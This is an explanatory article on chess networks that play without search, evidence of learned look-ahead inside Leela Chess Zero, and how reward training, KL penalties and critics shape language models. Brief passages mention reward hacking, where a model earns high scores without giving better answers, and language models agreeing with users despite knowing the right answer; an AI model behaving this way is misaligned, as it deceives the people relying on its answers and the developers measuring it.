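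To reduce the problem in games against people and bots, the team had Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when all five had estimates above 99%. The team also reset a move's value to 50% if the move would repeat the position for the third time. The program therefore did not play entirely without search. Its Lichess ratings include some help from Stockfish, though only after the network had reached an overwhelming advantage.

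### Illegal moves

All the programs in the tournament received a list of legal moves from outside the network. To see what the networks had learned about the rules, the team removed this list and let each network choose from all 1,968 moves that can ever be legal in chess.

| Test positions | Legal choices, action values | Legal choices, move prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Openings | 0.0% | 100.0% |
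| Puzzles | 10.5% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary games | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Stockfish evaluates only legal moves, so the action-value network was never trained on illegal ones, and its estimates for them are essentially arbitrary. A typical position has more than 1,900 illegal moves, and the highest of so many arbitrary estimates will usually exceed the best estimate for a legal move.

The move predictor divides its probability among all 1,968 moves. When training raises the probability of Stockfish's choice, it lowers the probability of the rest, including the illegal ones. The network therefore learns which moves are legal without being given the rules. Mészáros and colleagues found that this knowledge extends to unfamiliar positions. They removed from the training data all positions with more pieces of a kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens. Their move predictor still made legal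 moves in 97.2% of such positions from real games, and in 90.2% of artificial ones with up to 15 white knights. In the puzzles of this kind, its only illegal moves were attempts to move a pinned piece, which would have exposed its own king.

In normal play the action-value network's gap is harmless, because a program removes illegal moves before choosing. But the result shows a general weakness of picking the highest estimate. If the allowed options include some outside the range of the training data, this rule will select those whose values are overestimated. A model that predicts choices tends not to pick ones that never appeared in its data, whether or not they are good.

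### Predicting the next few positions

Ye and colleagues tried to improve the move predictor by having it also predict what comes after the move. Their model, DiffuSearch, uses discrete diffusion, a method that fills in a blank sequence over several rounds. It starts with the current position and blanks for the next four moves and the three positions between them. In each of 20 rounds, the network predicts all the blanks at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and erases the rest. The program then plays the first move in the finished sequence. Because the network fills in the blanks together, its prediction of a later position can change its choice of the first move.

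During training, Stockfish chose the moves for both sides. The team compared DiffuSearch with the three kinds of predictor from DeepMind's study, all using networks of about 7 million weights. They also tested a tree search that used the move predictor to suggest moves and the position-value network to evaluate positions.

| System | Elo after 10,000 games | Elo after 100,000 games |
|---|---|---|
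| Move prediction | 1075 | 1467 |
| Position values | 1028 | 1078 |
| Action values | 1294 | 1521 |
| Tree search, 100 simulations | 1186 | 1469 |
| DiffuSearch | 1728 | 1995 |

DiffuSearch was more than 500 points stronger than the move predictor at both sizes, and it also beat the tree search. But the tree search relied on the weak position-value network, which seriously weakened it. A search with Leela's values would have been much stronger.

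The team describes its method as implicit search, but another of its tests makes that description uncertain. After training on 10,000 games, the plain move predictor chose Stockfish's move 22.1% of the time and DiffuSearch 41.3%. When the team replaced Stockfish's future moves in the training data with random legal moves and the positions they led to, accuracy was still 39.5%. When the positions were random too, it fell to 22.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how moves change the board, and little from seeing good continuations. This knowledge might help the network look ahead, or it might only help it assess the current position.

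The predictions also become less reliable for moves further ahead. In the model trained on 10,000 games, the first move was almost always legal, but the fourth was legal only about half the time. The largest training set had a hundredth as many games as DeepMind's, so it is not known whether the advantage would last with more data.

### Reward training for play without search

Leela's policy learns which moves a search prefers, but these are not necessarily the best moves for a program that plays without search. Miłosz and colleagues therefore took the Leela network that Monroe and colleagues had rated at 2374 and trained it further with reward. In August 2026 they reported the results. The network played against itself without search, and each move's effect on the expected score determined whether it became more or less likely:

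gain = (1 − v(next position)) − v(current position)

Here v is the network's estimate of the expected score for the side to move, from 0 to 1. If the current position is worth 0.50 and a move leads to one worth 0.40 to the opponent, the gain is 0.10, and training makes the move more likely. When a game ends, the actual result replaces the estimate.

Left alone, this kind of training tends to put nearly all the probability on one move, after which the program stops trying the others. The team added a KL penalty, a term that grows as the new policy moves away from the original one:

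penalty = β × Σ p_old(a) log(p_old(a) / p_new(a))

The constant β sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the original policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If training changes these to 25%, 70% and 5%, the sum is 0.34. If it changes them to 1%, 98% and 1%, the sum is 2.33. Both new policies prefer B, but the penalty strongly discourages the second because it cuts A from 60% to 1%. The team called this method prior-directed exploration, since the original policy determines which moves training continues to explore.

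After 2,000 training steps, the network solved 94.9% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%. Its accuracy in positions with a forced mate in four rose from 77% to 81%. Playing strength improved by about 12 Elo points in one version and 17 in another, each with a margin of error of about 8. The team warns that the larger figure is the best of many configurations and so probably overstates the gain. Swapping the two policies in the penalty, as is usual in reward training of language models, produced about the same playing strength.

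Without a penalty, the network ended up giving 99.9% of its probability to a single sequence of four opening moves. It was still about as strong as the original when it played its most probable moves, so losing variety barely affected its rating.

The team also trained a copy of the original network directly on puzzle solutions, without self-play. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, more than any of the reward-trained versions, but lost 258 Elo points. Puzzles always contain a winning tactic, unlike most positions in a game, so puzzle accuracy is an unreliable measure of strength once a network has trained on puzzles. In DeepMind's comparison, however, puzzle accuracy broadly agreed with game results.

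Reward training improved the network's choices almost entirely by promoting moves to which the network had already assigned a high probability. Among the puzzle positions where the original network chose wrongly, reward training corrected about 41% of those in which the right move had a probability above 30%. It corrected none of the 390 in which that probability was below 5%.

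## Looking ahead inside Leela Chess Zero's network

Leela's policy network gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, without any search outside the network. It might do this by recognising features of the current position that usually favour a certain move, or by working out some of what would happen next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that in some difficult positions the network represents a move it would play later and uses this information to choose the current one. They call this look-ahead.

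The network they studied has 15 layers and 109 million weights. Like Leela-CF, it treats each square as a token, so every square has its own list of numbers, which each layer updates. A move's score depends only on the final numbers for the squares where the piece starts and lands. The team guessed that information about later moves might also be stored in the numbers for the squares those moves involve.

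### Positions that need calculation

In the team's main example, White moves a knight to g6 with check, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives mate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

To find many such positions, the team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line. They discarded every puzzle in which a tiny Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to find that move. They kept a remaining puzzle only if the main network gave each of the solver's moves at least 50%. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because an unpredictable reply would leave no single follow-up move to look for.

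About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Many of them involve sacrifices. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, compared with 47% before the selection.

### Replacing the numbers on one square

Activation patching tests whether the numbers at one place inside a network matter to its output. It has three steps:

1. Run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy in which the winning move no longer works.
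2. Run it on the original again, but on one square in one layer, replace the numbers with those from the altered copy.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how far the probability of the winning move falls.

The team altered each position by adding or removing a pawn or by moving another piece. They chose changes that cut the main network's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affected the tiny network's output. Each change therefore had to matter for a reason that the tiny network did not detect.

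They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, because nothing else differed yet. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because the network computes the move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers, the landing square of the follow-up move, h4 in the example, had an unexpectedly large effect.

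In layer 10, patching this square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would cut 50% only to 37%.

### How information about the follow-up reaches the first move

In a transformer, attention heads carry information between tokens. Each of this network's 360 heads has a table of 4,096 weights that determine how much each square draws on every other. Head 12 in layer 12 often carried information from the square where the follow-up move lands to the square where the first move lands.

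The team set this weight to zero and left the head's other 4,095 unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 18%. Setting all the other weights in the head to zero had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such weights, so it is hard to explain this result as general damage to the network.

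The team also identified heads that mostly link squares one move apart for a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In longer puzzles, they took the heads for the piece that made the follow-up move and stopped them from carrying information out of that move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads partly to work out what a piece would do after a later move.

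Finally, the team trained a probe to find the follow-up's landing square from the network's internal numbers and the landing square of the first move. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Such high accuracy was possible because the team had selected puzzles with one predictable line. As with Karvonen's probes, the interventions are better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the network uses this information.

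In Filan's podcast interview *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner said some of the selected puzzles showed almost no effect. The team could explain many of these cases individually, but Jenner conceded that readers might not find this convincing. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single weight in head 12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

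### Longer lines and competing moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network on longer sequences of moves and reports look-ahead of up to seven moves, counting both sides' moves, so the seventh is the solver's fourth. Patching the square where the solver's third move lands had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. For the fourth move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better than it did on a random network.

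The effect was strongest when the opponent captured the piece the solver had just moved and the solver then played elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. It was weakest when the solver's next move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. This ordering mostly held at the start of a line and further along it. Head 12 also carried information back from the solver's later moves, especially in lines that ended in mate. Another head in the same layer mattered more in lines without a mate.

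Cruz also looked for positions with two competing lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested systematically. In about 600 of four million puzzles, the network gave two first moves at least 30% probability each, and both moves had a predictable reply and follow-up. Patching the square of one line's follow-up often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move.

Later moves in both lines therefore affect the choice. But this does not show that the network compares the lines and picks the better one. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's score makes the other move more likely, even if the network calculates the two scores separately.

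An informal test that Jenner described to Filan comes closer to showing that the network compares alternatives. In a few positions with two ways to begin a mating attack, the team interfered with one of them, and the network's estimate of its winning chances stayed high. When they interfered with both, the estimate fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. A program that values a position by its best available line would behave this way. The team never turned this into a full experiment.

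### A missed mate in one

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network, the one that Miłosz and colleagues later trained with reward. They approximated the calculations in each layer with features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here" or "my bishop can reach this square". To trace the chain of features behind a move, they switched off one feature at a time and measured how this changed the move's probability and the strength of later features.

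One of their positions has the same solution as the earlier example, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4. While the network was choosing the knight move, features for a rook attack were active on h4, and a feature in the last layer carried this information to g6. This is only one case, but it uses a different method to show the same kind of look-ahead in a second network.

Another position shows how the calculation can fail. White could give mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network rated a pawn capture on g7 slightly higher. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection with the mate, changed the network's choice completely. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect.

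| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | With the pawn's feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues suggest that the g2 pawn made White's position seem well defended, which led the network to choose a cautious move over an attacking one. A program that tried every legal move and checked for mate would have found the right move with or without the pawn.

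Such failures are rare. The network solved 99.6% of mates in one, 89.0% of mates in three and 70.7% of mates in five. The decline could be because looking further ahead is harder, or because its training included fewer long combinations.

### When the network finds a move and then rejects it

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* looked for where a solution is lost, mainly in the network from the 2024 study. The researchers passed each layer's numbers directly to the output stage to see which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped there. When these shortened versions played each other, the rating was 993 at layer 5, 1117 at layer 11 and 2268 for the full network, so the last few layers added more than half of the full network's rating.

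*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studied a Maia network that can play at different skill levels. The attention heads that mattered for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, were deeper in the network at higher skill levels. This links stronger play to later layers, but finding a fork requires little look-ahead because it is visible on the board after a single move.

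In many puzzles, Leela's network had the right move in a middle layer and then replaced it in a later one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using most of the 2024 study's criteria. Look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Removing the same weight in head 12 also still made the correct move less likely.

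About 87% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers then changed the numbers in layer 13 to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change corrected 519 wrong answers and made 129 correct ones wrong.

When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93% of the visits on average, so the network's training target would not have favored the quiet moves. A network can work out a good continuation and still not play it. Leela's network most likely did this because it learned a preference for safe moves that works in most training positions, then applied it where it was wrong.

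### General search or learned patterns

The network may have learned a general search, which proposes moves, works out the resulting positions and evaluates them, or it may have memorised many tactical patterns that span several moves. Either could explain all these results. Jenner discussed the question with a commenter under a blog post also called *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*.

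The commenter argued that patterns would be enough. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, the square g8 is covered and a rook can reach the h-file, then gradually learn exceptions, such as a black bishop that can return to h6 and block the rook's check. It would still need to know whether the rook can safely reach h4, so patching that square would damage this network too. Evidence that information about a later square matters therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

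Unfamiliar combinations might help distinguish between the two explanations. The commenter suggested training a network both to choose moves and to recognise forced mates, but leaving one tactic out of the examples of mates. The network should still recognise mates that use this tactic if it can play through the moves internally, but not if it depends on having seen the pattern labelled as a mate. None of the studies of Leela described above included this test.

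Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between patterns and search. A rule might apply only to a rook on h4, to any rook mate, or to any trapped piece, and it becomes more like a general method as it covers more cases. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, which fits the later evidence best. The heads that follow piece movements are useful in many positions, and head 12 does similar work at different points in a line, while a collection of separate patterns would not need such shared parts.

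But the network also handles mates differently from other wins, and Monroe and colleagues found features for familiar patterns, such as forks and pins, in networks of a related design. The missed mate in one is strong evidence that the network doesn't search exhaustively, even one move deep. It probably uses reusable parts to follow a few likely lines, then combines the results with learned preferences. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

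### Ordinary positions and other networks

How much look-ahead contributes to Leela's ordinary play is unknown. In the discussion under the post, Jenner said that the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, although the team had not measured this. Jenner added that much of the network's strength comes from consistently good decisions in normal positions. The puzzle-trained network of Miłosz and colleagues showed that puzzle results are a poor guide to ordinary play.

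In random positions from real games, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's two most probable moves and found an average overlap of only 7%. The network therefore calculates the scores of competing moves largely separately, in ordinary positions as well as tactical ones. Either a search or a network that recognises a different pattern for each move could work this way.

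Both Leela networks learned to predict moves that a search had preferred, so these findings do not show that predicting human moves would also produce look-ahead. Jenner told Filan that it would be worth testing whether chess models trained on written game records use their internal boards to plan.

Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models, since chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. They note that Pal and colleagues could partly predict a language model's later words from its internal numbers, but did not focus on whether this information affected the next word. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* compares Leela with language models that have a correct answer in their middle layers but give a wrong one, either because the prompt contains false examples or because the model tends to agree with the user.

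## How reward changes a language model's choice of words

A general language model first learns to predict the next word, much as a move predictor learns to predict the next chess move. Reward training then changes how likely the model is to write each word, but it normally adds no step that compares how well different words would turn out. When it answers, the model therefore works much like Leela's policy network playing without search. However, one common form of reward training can, in theory, bring a model arbitrarily close to always picking the best option, and some systems do compare value estimates while they write.

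### Sampling from a pretrained model

For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score called a logit. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(logit(a) / T) / Σ exp(logit(b) / T)

Here T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens b. If there were only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5.

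A model that has only learned to predict text continues a document in a way that would be plausible in its training data. After a maths problem, it might write a correct solution, a wrong one or another problem. Some of its samples are therefore already right. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that before reward training, the company's pretrained model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students.

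That model was trained to predict text written by other models as well as by people. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models among the web pages it had used for training, so the model may have learned indirectly from systems trained with reward.

### Reward from human ratings

To train a chatbot on human ratings, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, to predict these choices:

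chance that people prefer answer 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

An answer with a score of 2 should beat one with a score of 1 in 73% of comparisons. As with Elo ratings, only the difference between scores matters. The reward model can't match every rater's preferences, because raters often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two projects in which raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time.

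The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Only complete answers are scored, so it is hard to tell which words helped. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual method, therefore also trains a value network, or critic, to predict the final score from an unfinished answer.

Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.6 after the first paragraph, and the finished answer receives 0.9. In the simplest version of PPO, the next word gets an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and training makes that word more likely in that context. Other versions also use changes in the critic's prediction during the answer. If the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after a sentence, the drop counts against the words in that sentence, even if the prediction later rises again.

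*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains why developers keep the reward model fixed during this stage but continue to train the critic. The reward model scores finished answers, and keeping it fixed gives training a stable target. The critic predicts how well the current language model will finish an answer, so its predictions go out of date as the language model changes. Values in chess similarly depend on who plays the rest of the game.

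The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the language model the actor and the value network the critic. The critic makes the training signal less noisy, but the language model's own probabilities determine the words.

### DeepSeek-R1 and answers that a program can check

DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 and is no longer among the strongest models, but DeepSeek described its training in unusual detail. The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from the pretrained model. DeepSeek prompted R1-Zero to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. A program compared its mathematical answers with known solutions and ran its code on test cases. R1-Zero received a reward of 1 for a correct mathematical answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for using the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check.

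At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. After 10,400 steps, or about 5 million answers, its average accuracy on AIME 2024 had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. This stage of training included no examples of how to reason.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For the released model, DeepSeek alternated reward training with supervised training on selected answers. It also added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. Reward can therefore change a model's wording for reasons unrelated to finding the right answer.

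Writing and general conversation have no answer key, so DeepSeek scored them with reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3, another of its models, had judged. It used these reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer risked reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without giving better answers. A chess program's reward doesn't have this problem, because the rules define checkmate as a win.

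### GRPO on eight answers

DeepSeek trained R1 without a value network. Its method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes eight answers, and two are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

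Training then changes the weights much as AlphaGo's reward training did:

change in weights ∝ advantage × gradient of log p(answer)

GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a right answer contains a mistake that the model later corrects, training makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. It also makes a good opening less likely if the answer turns out wrong. As in AlphaGo's training, these errors tend to average out only over many examples.

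The size of the advantage depends on how rare success is. If only one of the eight answers is right, it gets +2.65 and the others −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. GRPO therefore can't reinforce a solution that never appears among the samples. The chess network that Miłosz and colleagues trained with reward was similarly limited when a move started out very unlikely.

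### Value networks for long answers

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever used chess to explain what a value function adds. A player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong without finishing the game. Likewise, a model that spends a thousand steps on an unpromising approach to a maths problem could learn that the approach was poor before it submits an answer. Methods such as GRPO instead score the final answer and apply that score to every step.

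DeepSeek left out the value network for practical reasons. The network is usually about as large as the language model, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It also has to predict the result of an unfinished answer, which is hard because models that reason at length often revise what they wrote earlier. In a DeepSeek test on mathematics, PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did almost as well.

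When Patel raised this difficulty, Sutskever replied that it showed too little faith in deep learning and predicted that value functions would become useful. But he said training could achieve the same things without them, only more slowly. His argument is about efficient training and does not imply that a finished model would compare values when it writes.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested why ordinary critics do poorly. They trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights to predict how often a fixed language model would finish a partial maths solution correctly. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than small ones, and results varied considerably between repeated runs.

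Shan and colleagues suggest that a critic may need to calculate for longer than one pass through a network allows. Results in complexity theory support this for some specially constructed problems, but not specifically for ordinary maths questions. The team therefore built a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. This critic was more accurate at every size, and larger versions did better.

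The critic also has to account for which model is solving the problem. When OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated the smaller model's chances of success, its typical error was about 36 percentage points, even with a prompt that described that model's size and average success rate. The new critic, trained on the smaller model's actual results, had a typical error of about 23 points. GPT-5 may well have judged the mathematics correctly but misjudged how often a weaker model would finish the solution.

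Shan and colleagues then used the critics to train a model with 8 billion weights, and compared the results on six mathematics tests.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no critic | 50.2% |
| PPO with an ordinary critic | 50.4% |
| PPO with a critic that reasons first | 51.9% |

Almost all of the improvement came from two of the tests, and the new method required about 2.1 times as much computation per step as standard PPO. Better value estimates therefore help, but this experiment gives no evidence that a critic greatly changes what reward training can achieve.

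*From Outcomes to Steps* (October 2026) uses a similar approach to train agents, which take many actions to complete a task. It gives the critic a second output, which predicts whether the agent will eventually succeed. Training then credits each step according to how that prediction changes.

### What the model computes when it answers

After reward training, a model still answers the same way, with a program picking each token from the model's probabilities. In ordinary use, no reward model scores the options, no checker tests them, and no critic predicts their outcomes.

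Unlike the outputs of DeepMind's action-value chess network, these probabilities are not estimates of success. Two opening words might lead to correct answers equally often, yet one might have a probability of 60% and the other only 5% because it is less common in English.

The model may still estimate its prospects internally, much as Leela's policy network represents some later moves while it calculates the probability of the first move. But these estimates affect which word it chooses only by changing the probabilities of the words.

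Developers can train a model to output estimates of values. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares the usual approach with Q-learning, which trains the logits to approximate action values. *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that learning values differs so much from predicting the next token that developers usually have to add new output layers.

### The KL penalty

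Many developers add a KL penalty to keep a model close to its earlier probabilities. The usual version takes the average under the new policy, so it swaps the two policies in the formula used for Leela:

objective = Σ p(a) r(a) − β Σ p(a) log(p(a) / p_old(a))

The first sum is the expected reward, and β sets the price of moving away from the old probabilities. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

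p(a) = p_old(a) × exp(r(a) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the formula into the objective turns it into

objective = β log Z − β × (KL divergence of p from the formula's policy)

The first term does not depend on p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the formula gives the best policy.

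In the three-move example, let the old probabilities be the human frequencies and the reward be each move's winning chance, from 0 to 1. With β at 0.05, the products before dividing by Z are

- A: 0.6 × exp(0.48 / 0.05) = 8,859
- B: 0.3 × exp(0.55 / 0.05) = 17,962
- C: 0.1 × exp(0.41 / 0.05) = 364

They add up to 27,185, so B gets 66%. The table shows how the best policy changes with β.

| β | A | B | C | Games won on average |
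|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 49.4% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 33% | 8% | 49.8% |
| 0.05 | 33% | 66% | 1% | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 99.8% | close to 0% | 55.0% |

With a strong penalty, the trained model is still close to a predictor of human moves. As the penalty's weight β falls to zero, the model approaches the evaluator's choice of always playing B. In this theory, predicting and evaluating therefore differ in degree, and a model that outputs only probabilities can choose exactly as an evaluator would.

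The old probabilities still matter when β is above zero. With β at 0.05, the formula multiplies B's odds against A by about four. That is enough to make B more likely than A if B started at 30%, but a move that started at one in a million would remain extremely rare. A move that started at zero stays at zero for any value of β.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard way to update a belief given new evidence. The pretrained model is the starting belief, and the reward is the evidence. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the formula makes right answers more common as a group but doesn't change how common they are relative to each other. If the pretrained model wrote one correct proof twice as often as another, the ideal new model would too.

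Real training may not reach this ideal. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero. Taken literally, the formula would then multiply the odds of a right answer against a wrong one by exp(1,000), so the model would almost never get a question wrong if the pretrained model sometimes solved it. This is only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales the rewards. But R1-Zero still got about 22% of its AIME answers wrong, so either its training stopped well short of the ideal or what it learned did not fully carry over to new questions. DeepSeek also replaced the old model in the penalty with the latest version every 400 steps, which let R1-Zero move much further from its starting point than a fixed penalty would have.

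The penalty may also matter less in practice than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that using the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original.

### Reading probabilities as action values

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, take this further and argue that a language model is secretly an action-value function. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the probability of token a after text s is

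p(a | s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β)

This is softmax with Q in place of the logits and β in place of the temperature. A model trained to this optimum would therefore encode each token's action value in its logits, although nobody had trained it to output values.

These action values are not chances of success. They also include the cost of departing from the old probabilities, now and later in the text:

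Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log p_old(a | s) + V(next state)

In the three-move example, every game ends after the choice, so V(next state) is zero. With β at 0.05, Q is 0.45 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.29 for C. With β at 0.5, it is 0.22 for A and −0.05 for B. A has the highest implicit value in the second model even though B wins more often, because the penalty for switching from A to B is larger than the gain from the extra wins.

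Comparing the new probabilities with the old ones separates the two parts. With β at 0.05, training multiplies B's probability by 2.20 and A's by 0.54, and 0.05 × log(2.20 / 0.54) is 0.07, the difference between their winning chances. Someone who knew β and had the model from before and after ideal training could therefore work out how much better B is than A. They could not recover the winning chances themselves, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

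The argument holds only if training has reached the optimum for a given reward with a KL penalty. It also leaves the logits partly undetermined, since adding the same number to all of them changes the implied values but not the probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any language model is optimal for some reward function, even a model that has never received reward or has random weights. For example, a network that imitates beginners' blunders is optimal for a reward that favours those blunders. Calling a model an action-value function therefore does not show that it estimates success at the task its developers care about.

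Rafailov and colleagues tested a model with 2.8 billion weights that had been trained on pairs of better and worse summaries. The training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changed the salary offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and turned the entry-level job into a management position. They then scored each word by comparing its probability under the trained model with its probability under the original model. The scores picked out both errors, while most other words scored about the same as before. The training data showed only which whole summary was better, so this suggests that the model had learned which words mattered, although a few chosen examples are weak evidence.

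The team also tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts instead of one. This should find better summaries if the probabilities contain values. Keeping five texts raised by 10–15% the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse. The implicit values were therefore useful, but a wider search also selected more texts that they wrongly rated highly.

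### Training without the penalty

When developers drop the KL penalty, the only objective is to maximize expected reward. In the three-move example, the best policy then plays B every time, whether B wins 99% of its games or only slightly more than A. Its probabilities no longer show how much better B is, so the method for recovering differences in value stops working.

For text, the policy that earns the most reward writes only the highest-scoring answer, or any mixture of answers if several tie for the top score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite work on translation, stories and computer code in which reward training made text less varied or less fluent. They stress that it would happen even if the reward were perfect. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues trained without a penalty showed a mild form of collapse when it settled on one opening.

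In practice, training starts from the pretrained model and takes a limited number of small steps towards high reward, so much of the model's original variety can survive even without a penalty. But without the penalty, the formula no longer describes where training is heading, and the model's probabilities cannot generally be interpreted as values.

### Choosing words with a value model

Some systems do compare values while they write. In value-guided decoding, a separate network estimates the future reward after each possible next token. *Merge and Guide* (2025) multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the exponential of this estimate and picks the token with the highest product.

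This applies the KL formula when the program chooses, instead of building it into the weights. If the program divides the winning chances by 0.05, it gets the three products calculated above and picks B. If it divides them by 0.5, the products are 1.57 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.23 for C, so it picks A.

According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), the main drawback is that the program has to score every candidate at every step. Token values are also hard to learn. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticises earlier methods for training the estimate at every token towards the same final reward, even though some tokens affect the result much more than others.

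Many systems therefore compare longer pieces of text. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trained a value model on 2.5 million pieces of reasoning written by DeepSeek's models. It labelled every token with the final outcome of its piece (right, wrong or unfinished). A search then uses the value model's predictions of that outcome to decide which partial solutions to continue.

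*KARL* (2026) applies the same method to agents that it had already trained with reward. At each step, the agent writes two possible continuations, a value model with 4 billion weights estimates the chance of success after each, and the program keeps the one with the higher estimate. The system chooses between continuations as a chess program chooses between positions, but the language model still picks the words within each continuation by their probabilities.

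### Tree search over text

Researchers have also tried to apply AlphaZero's kind of search to text. DeepSeek divided answers into steps and used tree search, guided by a value model, to find solutions. It then trained the language model and the value model on those solutions, hoping to repeat AlphaZero's cycle of improvement.

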